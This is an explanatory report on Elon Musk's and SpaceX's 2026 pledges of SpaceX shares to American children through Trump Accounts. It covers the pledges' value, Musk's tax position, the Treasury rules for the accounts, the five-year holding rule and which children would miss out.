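# Elon Musk's pledge of one SpaceX share to every American child

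## What did Musk promise, and what has happened since?

In October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket and artificial intelligence company SpaceX, promised on X (formerly Twitter) to give one SpaceX share to every child in America. He said the shares would come from his own holding in 2027. He was responding to Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, which had just committed 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. In late November SpaceX pledged another share for each child. Together, the two pledges are the largest anyone has made to Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for American children. As of 8 December 2026, neither Musk nor SpaceX had delivered any shares.

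### SpaceX and what one share of it is

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build rockets. The company launches satellites for governments and businesses, and it sells internet access through its own satellite network, Starlink. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which developed the Grok chatbot, so SpaceX shareholders now own part of an AI developer too. Without that merger, the pledge would have little to do with the argument over who should own the wealth that AI produces.

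Ordinary investors could not buy SpaceX stock on an exchange until June 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) at $135 a share. That price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*. The IPO was the largest in history, raising $85.7 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast. The stock rose for a few days, then fell more than a third from its peak. On Friday 16 October, the last trading day before Musk's promise, it closed at $146.03, valuing the company at about $2 trillion.

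*Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) cites the company's quarterly filing, which lists 13.58 billion shares outstanding on 15 October. One share is therefore one part in 13.58 billion of SpaceX, with a claim to that fraction of any dividend. About 8.25 billion of the shares are Class A, with one vote each, and 5.33 billion are Class B, with ten. A child with one Class A share would have roughly one vote in 62 billion, and Musk controls about 82% of the votes. The gift would expose the child to changes in the stock's price but give them practically no say in how the company is run.

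### The October pledge

Anthropic announced its fund on Sunday 18 October. Musk replied on X, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and later added, "This is what I will be doing." *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) times the pledge itself at just before 4 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 19 October. "Next year," Musk wrote, "I will give one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America." He ended with, "This will be the first of many." The pledge came the morning after Anthropic's announcement, although some accounts put his response days later.

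That was the entire text, and it left out most of what a family would want to know. Musk did not say whether "kid" meant everyone under 18. Users of X asked him whether he meant all children living in the country or only citizens, and Berkowitz found no reply. "Next year" could have meant any month of 2027. Musk also did not say how he would deliver the shares. Trump Accounts were the obvious candidate, since nearly 70 million existed by then and Treasury rules issued in September had allowed them to receive gifts of stock, but he did not mention them. Egypt Independent's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share* (2026), a CNN report, called the proposal "thin on detail" and doubted whether every child would be eligible. "First of many" could have meant more shares for the same children, a repeat every year, or similar gifts from other rich people.

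Musk had not confirmed the number of children or the age limit, so reporters assumed the pledge covered everyone under 18. They multiplied Census Bureau figures of 72 or 73 million people by Friday's closing price and estimated the gift at between $10.5 billion and $10.7 billion. Newsday's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026), an Associated Press report, used the higher count.

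Musk's pledge was probably not wholly improvised, though he posted it before dawn, a day after an announcement by a competitor, Anthropic. In June, Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* described talks about such a gift, though it was unclear then whether Musk had agreed to anything. When the accounts launched in July, Treasury officials told reporters that they would accept stock as well as cash, and President Trump told CNBC that he expected Musk to follow through, according to Semafor's *white house marks trump accounts launch*. Musk had not yet commented publicly. Anthropic's news therefore seems to have determined the timing and the slogan ("directly to the public"), but the idea had been in circulation for about four months.

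Musk was an early ally and donor of Trump's, spent four months in 2025 running the administration's budget-cutting effort, and then fell out with him badly. Semafor judged in June that any stock donation would help cement their reconciliation. Later on 19 October, Trump said the gift would go through his programme, Trump Accounts. This was the pledge's first delivery route, and it came from Trump rather than Musk. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) noted the next day that there were no detailed eligibility rules or transfer schedule.

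### What a Trump Account is

A Trump Account is an investment account for a child whose gains are not taxed until the money is withdrawn. Congress created the accounts in the 2025 tax and spending law, and they opened for contributions on 4 July 2026. To qualify, a child must have a valid Social Security number and be under 18 at the end of the year in which the account begins. US citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can also receive a one-time $1,000 payment from the government.

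The Treasury announced on 1 October that it had finished automatically enrolling eligible children in Trump Accounts. This added more than 60 million accounts to those that parents had already requested, bringing the total to nearly 70 million. But a parent or guardian still has to claim the child's account through an official app and verify their own identity before they can manage it. *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that the same steps are required to access any contributions. Millions of children may have an account that nobody in the family has ever looked at. Unclaimed accounts were a minor administrative matter in October, but by the end of November they had become the main uncertainty about how many children would get SpaceX stock.

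### The November announcement

On Wednesday 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, Musk and SpaceX each made a statement. Musk again posted his on X: "Every child in America will receive two SpaceX shares ..." *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that this doubled the October offer and noted that the stock had fallen about 13% since then.

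SpaceX (2026) published a more careful version on its investor relations site. The company committed to contribute "one newly issued share" of Class A stock to "every currently active Trump Account". It said Musk would "personally match the number of shares donated by SpaceX" as part of the pledge he had already made. SpaceX explained that it is building "the infrastructure of the future" and that ownership of it "should extend to the next generation of Americans".

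Musk's personal promise remained what it had been in October, one share per child from his own holding, although CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026) and most headlines presented the news as Musk doubling his commitment. The second share comes from SpaceX, which will create it for the purpose, so all of the company's shareholders bear the cost of that share. Musk is the largest of them, with roughly 45% of the stock.

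The other difference is who would receive the shares. Musk wrote of every child in America, while SpaceX referred to accounts. The country has 72 or 73 million minors and fewer than 70 million accounts, so at least 2 or 3 million children would be left out, including any child without a Social Security number. People asked about citizenship in October, and this is the closest they have had to an answer. Under the rules as Lin described them, a child must be a citizen to get the government's $1,000, but the account itself depends on having a Social Security number. Some children who are not citizens have a number, but children living in the country illegally generally do not.

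The word "active" could shut out far more children than that. SpaceX has not said whether an account that the Treasury opened automatically, and that no parent has claimed, counts as active, and it has not said how many accounts it has in mind. The possible answers are tens of millions apart:

- If every account in existence is active, the number is close to 70 million.
- If an account has to hold some money, it is a little over 27 million, going by White House figures of 1 December. Most of these are accounts into which the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan paid $250 each.
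- If a parent has to have claimed the account, the starting point is lower still. Fewer than 10 million of the accounts that existed in October came from families who had signed up for themselves, although parents have claimed several million more since.

Musk promised to match the number of shares SpaceX donates, so a narrow definition would shrink both gifts. He could meet the exact terms of the November commitment and still fall well short of "every kid in America".

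The word "currently" raises a similar but smaller problem. Read strictly, it fixes the list of recipients as of 25 November 2026. A baby born in the spring of 2027 would then get nothing from SpaceX, and nothing from Musk either if he matches only what SpaceX gave, even though that baby will be a kid in America in the year he named in October. Neither the company nor Musk has addressed this case.

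Still, the announcement confirmed that the shares will go through Trump Accounts, which until then only the president had said. Because the accounts have an age limit, "kid" now means a person under 18. Musk gave no dates in his post of 25 November, but by the 28th Lin had reported, based on Musk's later posts, that SpaceX would transfer its shares in December 2026 and Musk would contribute his own in June 2027. The December transfer, which covers half of the gift, is earlier than anything Musk had offered in October.

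On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Musk went further in a post that Lin also reported, promising to give all American children one more SpaceX share "every year". This looks like his own explanation of "first of many", and it would turn a single gift into a standing programme. It is also the vaguest of his promises. He has not said when the yearly gifts would begin, whether they would end, or whether the share due in June 2027 is the first of them, and SpaceX did not mention them in its release. SpaceX did warn in the release that its plans, which include the company's own gift, carry risks beyond its control, "including third-party and government approvals", and that it takes on no duty to update its forward-looking statements unless the law requires it. Listed companies attach such warnings to almost everything, so this is weak evidence of second thoughts, but it does show that on 25 November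 SpaceX was describing an intention and might still need some approvals.

### Where things stood in early December

On Sunday 6 December, Musk wrote on X that he hoped SpaceX could distribute the first shares "within a week or so", and that his own would follow once his lockup expired the following June. An IPO usually includes a lockup, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling their stock for a set period. *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* (Tronco, 2026) reported that Musk's lasts 366 days from the June 2026 listing. The lockup probably explains why he wrote "next year" in October instead of offering the shares at once.

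The general lockup on SpaceX stock was shorter, at 180 days, and was due to end on Tuesday 8 December, two days after Musk's post, according to The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026), which drew on CNBC. In July, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, promised more than 2 million of her own shares to Trump Accounts, and her first distribution is also set for December. Musk and Shotwell may well have been waiting for the 180 days to end, though this is an inference from the dates.

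Musk's post was a reply to Brad Gerstner, an investor and a leading advocate of Trump Accounts, who had written that parents had claimed 3 million accounts in the previous seven days. The White House had counted nearly 1 million over the five days before 1 December. Nobody has separated the effect of the promised free stock, the obvious explanation for the jump, from that of the publicity the Treasury was already giving the programme. Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026) records that on 24 November, the day before the SpaceX announcement, officials were urging parents to download the app and claim their accounts.

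Musk gave parents the same advice on 6 December: "Be sure to claim your child's account!" CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* (2026) reported it the next day. The advice makes most sense if claiming affects who gets a share, and if an account claimed in December still counts as "currently active" in the sense used on 25 November. Musk may equally have meant only that parents need to claim an account to see what is in it. Tronco reported that, as of 8 December, SpaceX had not said publicly which reading was correct. A parent who wants the shares has good reason to claim the account in the meantime.

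## How much is the gift worth, and what would it cost Musk?

Musk promised shares rather than dollars, so the value of his gift changes with the price of SpaceX stock. One share for every child was worth about $10.5 billion just before his October post and about $9.5 billion by early December. He would give up roughly 1.5% of the shares he owns. He could recover some of the cost through lower taxes. One law professor has estimated that saving at about $7 billion, but Musk would need an enormous taxable income to save close to that much.

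### The value of one share per child

In *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, Burleigh (2026) estimated the gift's value at $10.5 billion by multiplying roughly 72 million children by the previous Friday's closing share price of $146.03.

Other outlets valued the same promise at $10 billion to nearly $11 billion. The share price explains more of the spread than the number of children, since using the Associated Press's count of 73 million instead of 72 million adds only about $150 million. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put the gift at roughly $10.8 billion, which is what 72 million shares would be worth at $150 each. Marketplace's *Who will Anthropic and Elon Musk's philanthropic plans benefit?* (2026) also gave a price of about $150, but reported a total of roughly $10 billion from Ray Madoff, a professor at Boston College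 Law School, who was presumably rounding.

The share price was also changing quickly that week. Google Finance showed it at $156.76 on the afternoon of Tuesday 13 October, three trading days before the close that reporters used. At Tuesday's price the gift would have been worth $11.3 billion.

The share price has since fallen. EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) reported a price of $134 before the market opened on Monday 7 December, up 1.51%. That implies a close of about $132 on Friday 4 December, nearly 10% below the October price.

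Musk expects to hand over his shares in June 2027, when the price could be very different. The table shows what one share for each of 72 million children would be worth at several prices, including 50% below and 50% above the early December level. The last column adds the share that SpaceX promised in November.

| SpaceX share price | Musk's shares | Musk's and SpaceX's shares together |
|---|---|---|
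| $66 (50% below early December) | $4.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $127.44 (25 November 2026) | $9.2 billion | $18.4 billion |
| $132 (4 December 2026) | $9.5 billion | $19.0 billion |
| $146.03 (16 October 2026) | $10.5 billion | $21.0 billion |
| $198 (50% above early December) | $14.3 billion | $28.5 billion |

Swings of that size are plausible for this stock. Between its listing in June and the middle of October, it traded as low as $104.83 and as high as $225.64, according to Google Finance. A price of $198 would fall within that range, but $66 would be far below it.

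The number of recipients could affect the cost even more than the share price. In November Berkowitz valued the two shares at $18.35 billion, while Lin put them at nearly $18 billion. They used the same closing price, but Berkowitz counted about 72 million children and Lin counted nearly 70 million Trump Accounts. The unsettled meaning of "currently active" makes a much larger difference. At $132 a share, every 10 million accounts cost each donor $1.3 billion. Musk gives away $9.2 billion if all 70 million accounts qualify, but $3.6 billion if only the 27 million or so that hold some money do. The lower figure is less than he would give to all 70 million accounts if the stock lost half its value.

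### How much of Musk's stock it would take

Musk owned about 4.8 billion SpaceX shares, according to an August filing that Burleigh cites. Giving away 72 million of them would reduce his holding by 1.5%. Public Technologies' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk disposes of 11,390 common shares for $105.32 each* (2026) summarises an earlier filing, from June, which showed that Musk's trust held 842 million Class A shares and 3.79 billion Class B shares, or 4.63 billion in all. The gift would be just under 1.6% of that total.

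Goswami put the gift at approximately 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings. That lower figure may come from a broader count of his shares. Burleigh reports that Musk's total rises to 6.4 billion shares when unvested awards and stock options are included. The 72 million shares in the gift are 1.1% of that total.

The broader count is a poor guide to what Musk can give away, because it includes about 1.3 billion shares that he might never own outright. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its IPO, he can already vote these shares, but he keeps the first billion only if the company reaches a series of stock market values, from $500 billion up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million people. For the remaining 302 million, the company has to reach similar values and complete data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of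 computing a year. SpaceX is unlikely to meet either set of conditions by June 2027, so 1.5% is the better figure.

Lin reports that Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, but his 4.8 billion shares are only 35% of the 13.58 billion outstanding. Lin's figure probably includes the 1.3 billion restricted shares, which would bring Musk's portion to 45%.

The 72 million shares are 0.53% of SpaceX. If Musk gives Class A shares, he gives up only about 0.1% of all the votes.

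Musk has lost more than eight times the October pledge's original value through an ordinary movement in SpaceX's stock. Between 16 October and 25 November, the share price fell by $18.59, which cut the value of his 4.8 billion shares by about $89 billion. Burleigh put his fortune at $904 billion, so a $10.5 billion gift would be 1.2% of it.

Musk's Thanksgiving promise of another share every year would cost him much more than the single share per child he offered in October. Giving 72 million shares a year for 18 years would take 1.3 billion shares, or 27% of those he owns now. He could afford it, since at that rate his holding would last more than 65 years.

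### Who pays for SpaceX's share

When Musk gives away shares he already owns, the total number of SpaceX shares stays the same, so every other shareholder keeps the same fraction of the company and Musk bears the entire cost.

SpaceX will receive no money for the new shares it creates, so the same business will be divided among more shares, diluting the value of each existing one. If SpaceX issues 70 million new shares, the total rises from 13.58 billion to 13.65 billion, and an investor who owned 1% of the company then owns 0.995%. Lin estimates the dilution at about 0.5%. At $132 a share, that is a loss of roughly 68 cents a share, or $51 for someone with $10,000 of SpaceX stock. Across all shareholders, the loss is about $9.2 billion, the value of the new shares.

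Musk's 45% portion of this is about $4.2 billion. Other investors, who made no pledge, would bear the remaining $5 billion or so, or somewhat more if Musk never earns his restricted shares. For the two gifts together, Musk would bear more than $13 billion of a total of about $18.5 billion.

Berkowitz judged that the giveaway was unlikely to have much impact on investors, and for a single year that seems right. The stock was down 4% on the afternoon of 13 October, about eight times the effect of the dilution. Still, SpaceX's shareholders seem to get little in return. Lin quotes Christopher Brankin, an adviser at the brokerage Mitrade, who expects the gift to produce a generation of future clients for trading platforms, but that would mainly benefit brokers.

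A tax deduction might reduce the cost for them, since companies can deduct charitable gifts from taxable profit. But SpaceX may not have much profit to deduct from. Google Finance showed a loss of 68 cents a share in October.

### Could Musk save $7 billion in tax?

Madoff told Marketplace that if Musk gave the shares through a charity, the donation "could save him taxes equal to about $7 billion". She valued the gift at roughly $10 billion, so by her estimate taxpayers could in effect cover about 70% of it.

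*Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026) describes two tax benefits that US law gives donors whose stock has risen in value. A donor who has owned publicly traded stock for more than a year can give it to a private foundation and generally deduct its full market value from taxable income. The donor also owes no tax on the increase in price, because a gift is not a sale. Musk founded SpaceX, so nearly all the value of his shares comes from such an increase.

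Scott Hanson, cofounder of the wealth management firm Allworth Financial, told Lake that donors get no tax deduction for giving stock or money directly to a Trump Account. To get the deduction, a donor gives the shares to a charitable foundation, which then passes them on to the accounts.

Marketplace did not print Madoff's working, but ordinary federal tax rates come close to her figure. For a gift of $10 billion:

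- The top rate of income tax is 37%, so a full deduction could save up to $3.7 billion.
- If Musk sold the stock instead, he would owe 20% capital gains tax and a further 3.8% tax on investment income. By giving it away he avoids about $2.4 billion.

The tax saving comes to $6.1 billion. If the shares are worth $150 each, the gift of 72 million shares is worth $10.8 billion and the saving rises to $6.6 billion, which rounds to $7 billion. Musk would save no state income tax, because he lives in Texas, which has none.

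Estate tax can push the figure higher. Suppose Musk sold $10 billion of stock, paid the $2.4 billion in tax and left the rest to his heirs. Estate tax at 40% would take another $3 billion, leaving them about $4.6 billion. If he gave the stock to charity instead, the deduction would save him $3.7 billion, which he could leave to his heirs. They would keep $2.2 billion of that after estate tax. His family would be about $2.4 billion worse off, and lower taxes would account for the other $7.6 billion of the gift. Madoff's estimate falls between these results, so her arithmetic is sound. But she assumes that Musk would otherwise sell the shares and that he has enough income to deduct them from, and both assumptions are questionable.

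#### Would he have sold the shares?

Musk can avoid capital gains tax by keeping his stock, and he has shown little sign of wanting to sell. The June filing lists one sale, in April 2026, of 11,390 shares at $105.32 each, according to Public Technologies. That raised about $1.2 million, a tiny amount for someone with billions of shares. If he kept the stock until he died, his heirs would not owe tax on the gain before his death, because the law resets the purchase price to the market value at death. Giving the shares to charity would therefore save him $2.4 billion only if he would otherwise have sold them.

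#### Does he have enough income?

The deduction reduces taxable income, so it is worth little to someone with little taxable income. Musk's salary from SpaceX is $54,080 a year and has not changed since 2019, according to SpaceX. It was his only pay from the company in 2025.

The law also limits deductions for stock given to a private foundation to 20% of adjusted gross income each year, Lake reports, and lets the donor carry any excess forward for up to five years. If Musk had no income beyond his salary, he could deduct $10,816 a year, or about $65,000 over six years, for a gift of $10 billion. Those deductions would save him nothing, because to claim them he would have to give up a larger standard deduction, which is $16,100 for a single taxpayer in 2026.

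This is an extreme case. Musk has other companies and investments, and his income can jump when he exercises stock options. In 2021, after exercising Tesla options, he said he would pay more than $11 billion in tax that year. In a year like that, he could use a good part of the deduction.

To use the full $10 billion deduction, though, he would need $50 billion of income over six years, or more than $8 billion a year on average. Giving to a public charity instead of a private foundation would raise the annual limit to 30% of income and reduce the income he needs to about $33 billion. His savings would also depend on the type of income, because salary and most gains from exercising options are taxed at 37%, while long-term gains on stock are taxed at 20%. If Musk sold shares to create the income, the deduction would save him about $2 billion instead of $3.7 billion.

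#### The 2026 changes

The 2025 law that created Trump Accounts also made charitable deductions less generous from 2026. Donors can deduct only the part of their yearly gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income. For people in the top bracket, each dollar of deduction saves at most 35 cents, down from 37.

Both changes would cost Musk little compared with the limit based on his income. The 0.5% floor is one-fortieth of the 20% ceiling, so a donor who reaches the ceiling every year loses at most one-fortieth of the deduction. On a $10 billion deduction, that is $250 million, worth less than $90 million in tax. The 35-cent cap would cost about $200 million more. Together, the changes reduce the maximum income tax saving from $3.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

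Madoff's $7 billion figure is close to the most Musk could save, and he would save that much only if several conditions held at once. If he has $50 billion of highly taxed income and would otherwise have sold the stock, he saves about $5.8 billion under the 2026 rules, before any estate tax. If he would have kept the stock, the saving falls to $3.4 billion. If he would have kept the stock and also has little taxable income, he saves close to nothing while he is alive. His income is private, so outsiders cannot say which case is closest to his situation.

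Even in the best case, Musk would not make money from the gift. Selling $10 billion of stock would leave him about $7.6 billion after tax, while giving it away would save him at most $3.4 billion through the deduction. Madoff also argued that Musk and SpaceX would gain good publicity and benefit more from the plan than anyone who receives a share. That may be right, but the publicity would have to be worth several billion dollars to Musk for him to gain more by giving the stock away than by selling it.

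### What if he gave the shares directly?

Giving shares "directly to the public", as Musk's October slogan literally says, would be the worst option for his taxes, because a gift to a child, unlike a gift to a charity, earns no deduction. He also could not put the shares into Trump Accounts himself, since, according to Lake, only charities and governments (including tribal governments) can contribute stock to them.

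The donor normally pays any gift tax on a direct gift. In 2026 a person can give any number of people up to $19,000 each without owing gift tax or using any of a $15 million lifetime allowance. One SpaceX share is worth far less than $19,000, so a simple gift of one share to each child should be free of gift tax, even with 72 million recipients.

But that exclusion generally covers only gifts that the recipient can use at once. If Musk gave shares directly but barred children from selling them for years, the tax authorities might decide that the exclusion did not apply. He would then use up his lifetime allowance almost immediately and owe 40% on the rest, or about $4 billion on a $10 billion gift. He would owe no gift tax if he gave the stock to a charity, because gifts to charity are exempt whatever their size.

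### Why 2027?

The likely reason is Musk's 366-day lockup. If it began on the same day as the 180-day lockup for other holders, it ends around 12 June 2027, which fits the June transfer Lin reported.

The lockup may not have ruled out an earlier gift. Such agreements often let a shareholder give stock away if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. Getting 70 million children or their parents to accept them would be impractical, but one foundation could easily accept them. Musk might therefore have been able to move the shares to a foundation in 2026 and have it hold them until June.

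He would have had a tax reason to wait. Valuers usually price stock that can't be sold for months below its quoted price, so an early gift could have meant a smaller deduction. If he gives the shares to the charity after the lockup ends, he can expect to deduct their full market price on the day of the gift. He would claim the deduction on his 2027 tax return and have until 2032 to use any part that exceeded the income limit.

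## How can a share reach every child?

Musk has to give his SpaceX shares to a charity, which transfers them to the Treasury, and the Treasury passes them to the financial institution that holds the accounts. This route could reach nearly 70 million children without their parents filling in a form. It cannot reach children without a Social Security number, and if Musk delivers his shares in June 2027, it will also miss everyone born in 2009. The route depends on a Treasury rule from September 2026 that a court could overturn, because the law allows these accounts to invest only in broad index funds.

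### How the rules developed

The 2025 law left many details to the Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A*, or Notice 2025-68, set out their plans that December. Under the notice, parents, relatives and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year to a child's account. Musk's pledge would fall under a separate category, the qualified general contribution, in which a government or tax-exempt charity supplies the money and the Treasury distributes it to a whole class of children, such as everyone born in a certain year. These contributions have no annual limit, so Musk could add a share every year, as he promised at Thanksgiving, without reducing what a family can save.

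According to the notice, the index-fund restriction applies during the growth period, which ends on 31 December of the year in which the child turns 17. Until then, the money can go only into funds that track the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, or a similarly broad index of mostly US stocks. The funds cannot charge more than 0.1% a year or borrow to magnify their returns. Under these rules, a billionaire who wanted to give away stock would have had to arrange for someone to sell it first.

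On 2 July 2026, two days before the accounts opened for contributions, the Treasury said it would accept stock as well. *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) described large gifts of "readily tradable public company stock". The Treasury would have to approve the stock, and it would then follow the donor's instructions about which children to include. The Treasury did not say whether a child would own the donated stock or only benefit from its sale. Western CPE, which trains tax accountants, advised its readers to wait for proper rules. It wrongly predicted that the Treasury would sell the shares and buy index funds with the proceeds, which would have fitted the law well.

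In August the Treasury was still reading the index-fund restriction strictly. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) proposes to bar actively managed funds. It would also bar any fund that follows several indexes at once, because the law refers to "a qualified index" in the singular.

On 30 September, the Treasury published the rule that makes Musk's gift possible (Federal Register document 2026-20026). The rule lets the accounts hold donated stock and lets the Treasury open accounts for children whose parents have not applied. Musk may well have been thinking of the rule in October, when he thanked Brad Gerstner, who helped design the accounts, for "helping enable this".

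*Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the IRS had processed about 5.6 million applications before 30 July, although it considered 73.4 million children eligible. Officials estimated that only about half of eligible children would have been enrolled if parents had to apply, so without automatic enrolment the gift would probably have missed the rest.

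The September rule is temporary, but the Treasury has also proposed a matching permanent version. PolicyRisk's *Trump Accounts for Kids* (2026) gives 30 November as the deadline for comments. Temporary tax regulations expire after three years, so unless the Treasury makes this one permanent, it will lapse in September 2029. Many children who receive a SpaceX share in December 2026 will then still have more than two years to wait before they are allowed to sell it.

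### From Musk to the child's account

Musk decides how many shares to give, but the charity owns them once he transfers them. He could use either his private foundation (the Musk Foundation) or a public charity. The shares SpaceX promised in November also have to go through a charity, because SpaceX is not one itself.

The Treasury's phrase "readily tradable" suggests Class A shares, the kind SpaceX sold to the public. The gift would use less than 9% of the Class A shares Musk's trust held in June. The phrase may give Musk another reason to wait for his lockup to end, because even if a foundation accepted locked-up shares, the Treasury might refuse them until the foundation was free to sell.

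Next, the Treasury has to approve any gift of stock, Lake reports. That is probably one of the "government approvals" SpaceX mentioned in its November warning. Almazora reports that donors choose which children to include by birth year and geography, but that the group must contain at least 5,000 children.

This limit is relevant to which accounts SpaceX meant by "currently active". If donors can choose children only by age and place, SpaceX cannot limit its gift to accounts that parents have claimed. The Treasury also allows charitable gifts to go into unclaimed accounts. Many of those seem to hold money already, since far more accounts had a balance by 1 December than parents had claimed. The rules therefore support the broadest reading, under which nearly 70 million children would get a share. Musk's advice to parents to claim their accounts is a reason for some caution about that reading,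 and only SpaceX or the Treasury can confirm which accounts qualify.

After accepting the shares, the Treasury passes them to a trustee, a bank or other approved firm that holds the assets for the children. The Treasury chooses the trustee for every new account. It originally ruled out automatic enrolment, partly because privacy law restricts what it can disclose from tax returns. It then addressed the privacy problem by setting up a master group trust, which pools the assets of all the automatic accounts but keeps a separate account for each child. The trustee can buy and sell for the whole pool without seeing any family's tax data.

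The Treasury acts on the child's behalf until a parent claims the account. The trustee then moves the balance into an account the parent can manage, or the parent can move it to another financial firm. Under Notice 2025-68, such a move must include the whole balance, so a parent cannot move the index funds without the SpaceX share.

### The five-year holding rule

Parents can choose among the approved index funds. However, they cannot refuse donated stock, according to Almazora (2026) in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*. In most cases, nobody can sell the stock until five years have passed or the growth period has ended, whichever comes first.

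The wait therefore depends on the child's age. Suppose SpaceX delivers its shares on 15 December 2026:

- A 5-year-old has to keep the share until 15 December 2031.
- A child born in 2012 turns 17 in 2029 and can sell from 1 January 2030.
- A child born in 2009 can sell on 1 January 2027, after just over two weeks.

About 20 million children, those born from 2009 to 2013, would wait less than five years.

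The trustee can sell earlier only in a few situations, such as certain corporate transactions or the removal of the stock from a national exchange. Financial trouble at the company is not one of them. If the trustee sells too soon, it has to buy back the same number and class of shares.

The Treasury adopted the rule largely to attract donors. It wrote that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". Jane Ditelberg, chief tax strategist at the wealth manager Northern Trust, told CNBC that the rule also protects donors from a wave of selling that could push the share price down. If every family sold both promised shares at once, about 140 million shares, or 1% of SpaceX, would come onto the market. But the rule mostly postpones that risk, because roughly 50 million children would become free to sell the company's share on the same day in December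 2031.

Under the rule, families own a single stock, with all its risks, whether they want it or not. Carolyn Schenck, a former IRS lawyer now at the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, told CNBC that the recipient of a charitable gift normally has the final say, but here it is "the donor that's dictating the terms of the gift". Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, likes giving families more investment choices but objects that they have none in this case.

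Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, adds that conflict-of-interest rules bar some workers and their families from owning certain stocks. Federal ethics rules generally exempt small holdings, so one share should not be a problem for most government employees. A parent whose employer bans any holding in SpaceX would have more difficulty, since the parent could neither refuse the share nor sell it.

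### Can an index-fund account hold SpaceX stock?

Congress wrote the index-fund restriction into the law, so the Treasury cannot drop it on its own. The text, which CounselStack reproduces, defines an eligible investment as a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund that tracks a qualifying index, and SpaceX is not a fund. The Treasury may add conditions that a fund must meet, but these can only shorten the list of permitted funds. The law also requires the document creating each account to forbid investing any of the "account funds" in anything other than an eligible investment during the growth period.

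The Treasury's answer depends on those two words. The Treasury argues that donated stock differs from other investments because nobody uses account funds to buy it. On this reading, the law controls what a trustee does with the money in an account, and a SpaceX share that arrives as a gift was never part of that money.

The wording gives the Treasury some support, but Ditelberg said a court could see a requirement to hold individual shares as an investment decision. Ordinary trust law supports treating the choice to keep a stock as an investment decision, because a trustee who takes over a portfolio normally has to review it and decide which holdings to keep.

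The Treasury also weakened its own case in August, when it explained that the law's ban on funds that borrow should keep out higher-risk funds that do not suit many of the children. Its August proposal would forbid a fund that tracks two broad indexes, even though a single company's stock is usually riskier than such a fund.

A trustee who sold SpaceX stock too early would have a duty to buy it back, but using the sale proceeds would mean spending account funds on SpaceX stock. The Treasury's argument works only if that never happens, so the trustee would have to pay for the replacement shares in some other way.

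Western CPE raised a separate objection in August. A Trump Account is legally a kind of individual retirement account (IRA), and an IRA can accept new contributions only in cash. According to Notice 2025-68, the law treats a Trump Account like an ordinary IRA except where its section on Trump Accounts or the Treasury's regulations provide otherwise. The Treasury can therefore lift the cash requirement by regulation, since it comes from the general IRA rules. The index-fund restriction is harder to lift because it comes from the section on Trump Accounts.

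Until 2024, a court would probably have accepted the Treasury's view if the law was unclear and the view was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as Chevron deference, so a judge would now decide independently what the law means. Ditelberg would not predict the outcome, but said "there's room for a challenge here". The Treasury seems to have the weaker argument on the law's text and purpose.

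A lawsuit may never get that far. Anyone who sues has to show that the rule harms them, which is hard to do after receiving a free share. A parent with a conflict of interest at work might have a better case, as might a family that tried to turn the share down. State law generally gives people the right to disclaim an asset, and Ditelberg said it was unclear how the Treasury's rules would accommodate that right. If a court did strike down the rule after the shares had arrived, the obvious remedy would be for trustees to sell them and buy index funds. The children would keep the value of the gift at the time of the sale.

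### Which children would miss out?

The country has at least 2 or 3 million more children than Trump Accounts. The Treasury's figure of 73.4 million eligible children is slightly higher than the Census Bureau's count of all children, even though not every child is eligible. The Treasury may be including children in Puerto Rico and American children abroad, whom the usual Census total leaves out.

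The table shows who could receive each share if both arrive on schedule and unclaimed accounts count as active.

| Child | SpaceX's share, December 2026 | Musk's share, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 18 in late December 2026 | No | No |
| Born in 2009, has an account | Yes, if it arrives by 31 December | No |
| Born from 2010 to 25 November 2026, has an account | Yes | Yes |
| Born after 25 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
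| Has no valid Social Security number | No | No |

Part of the gap comes from the age limit, which is based on a child's age at the end of the calendar year. When the Treasury enrolled children on 1 October, roughly a million 17-year-olds were already ineligible because they would turn 18 before the end of 2026. They could account for a third or more of the gap, and nearly all of them will be adults before SpaceX delivers its shares.

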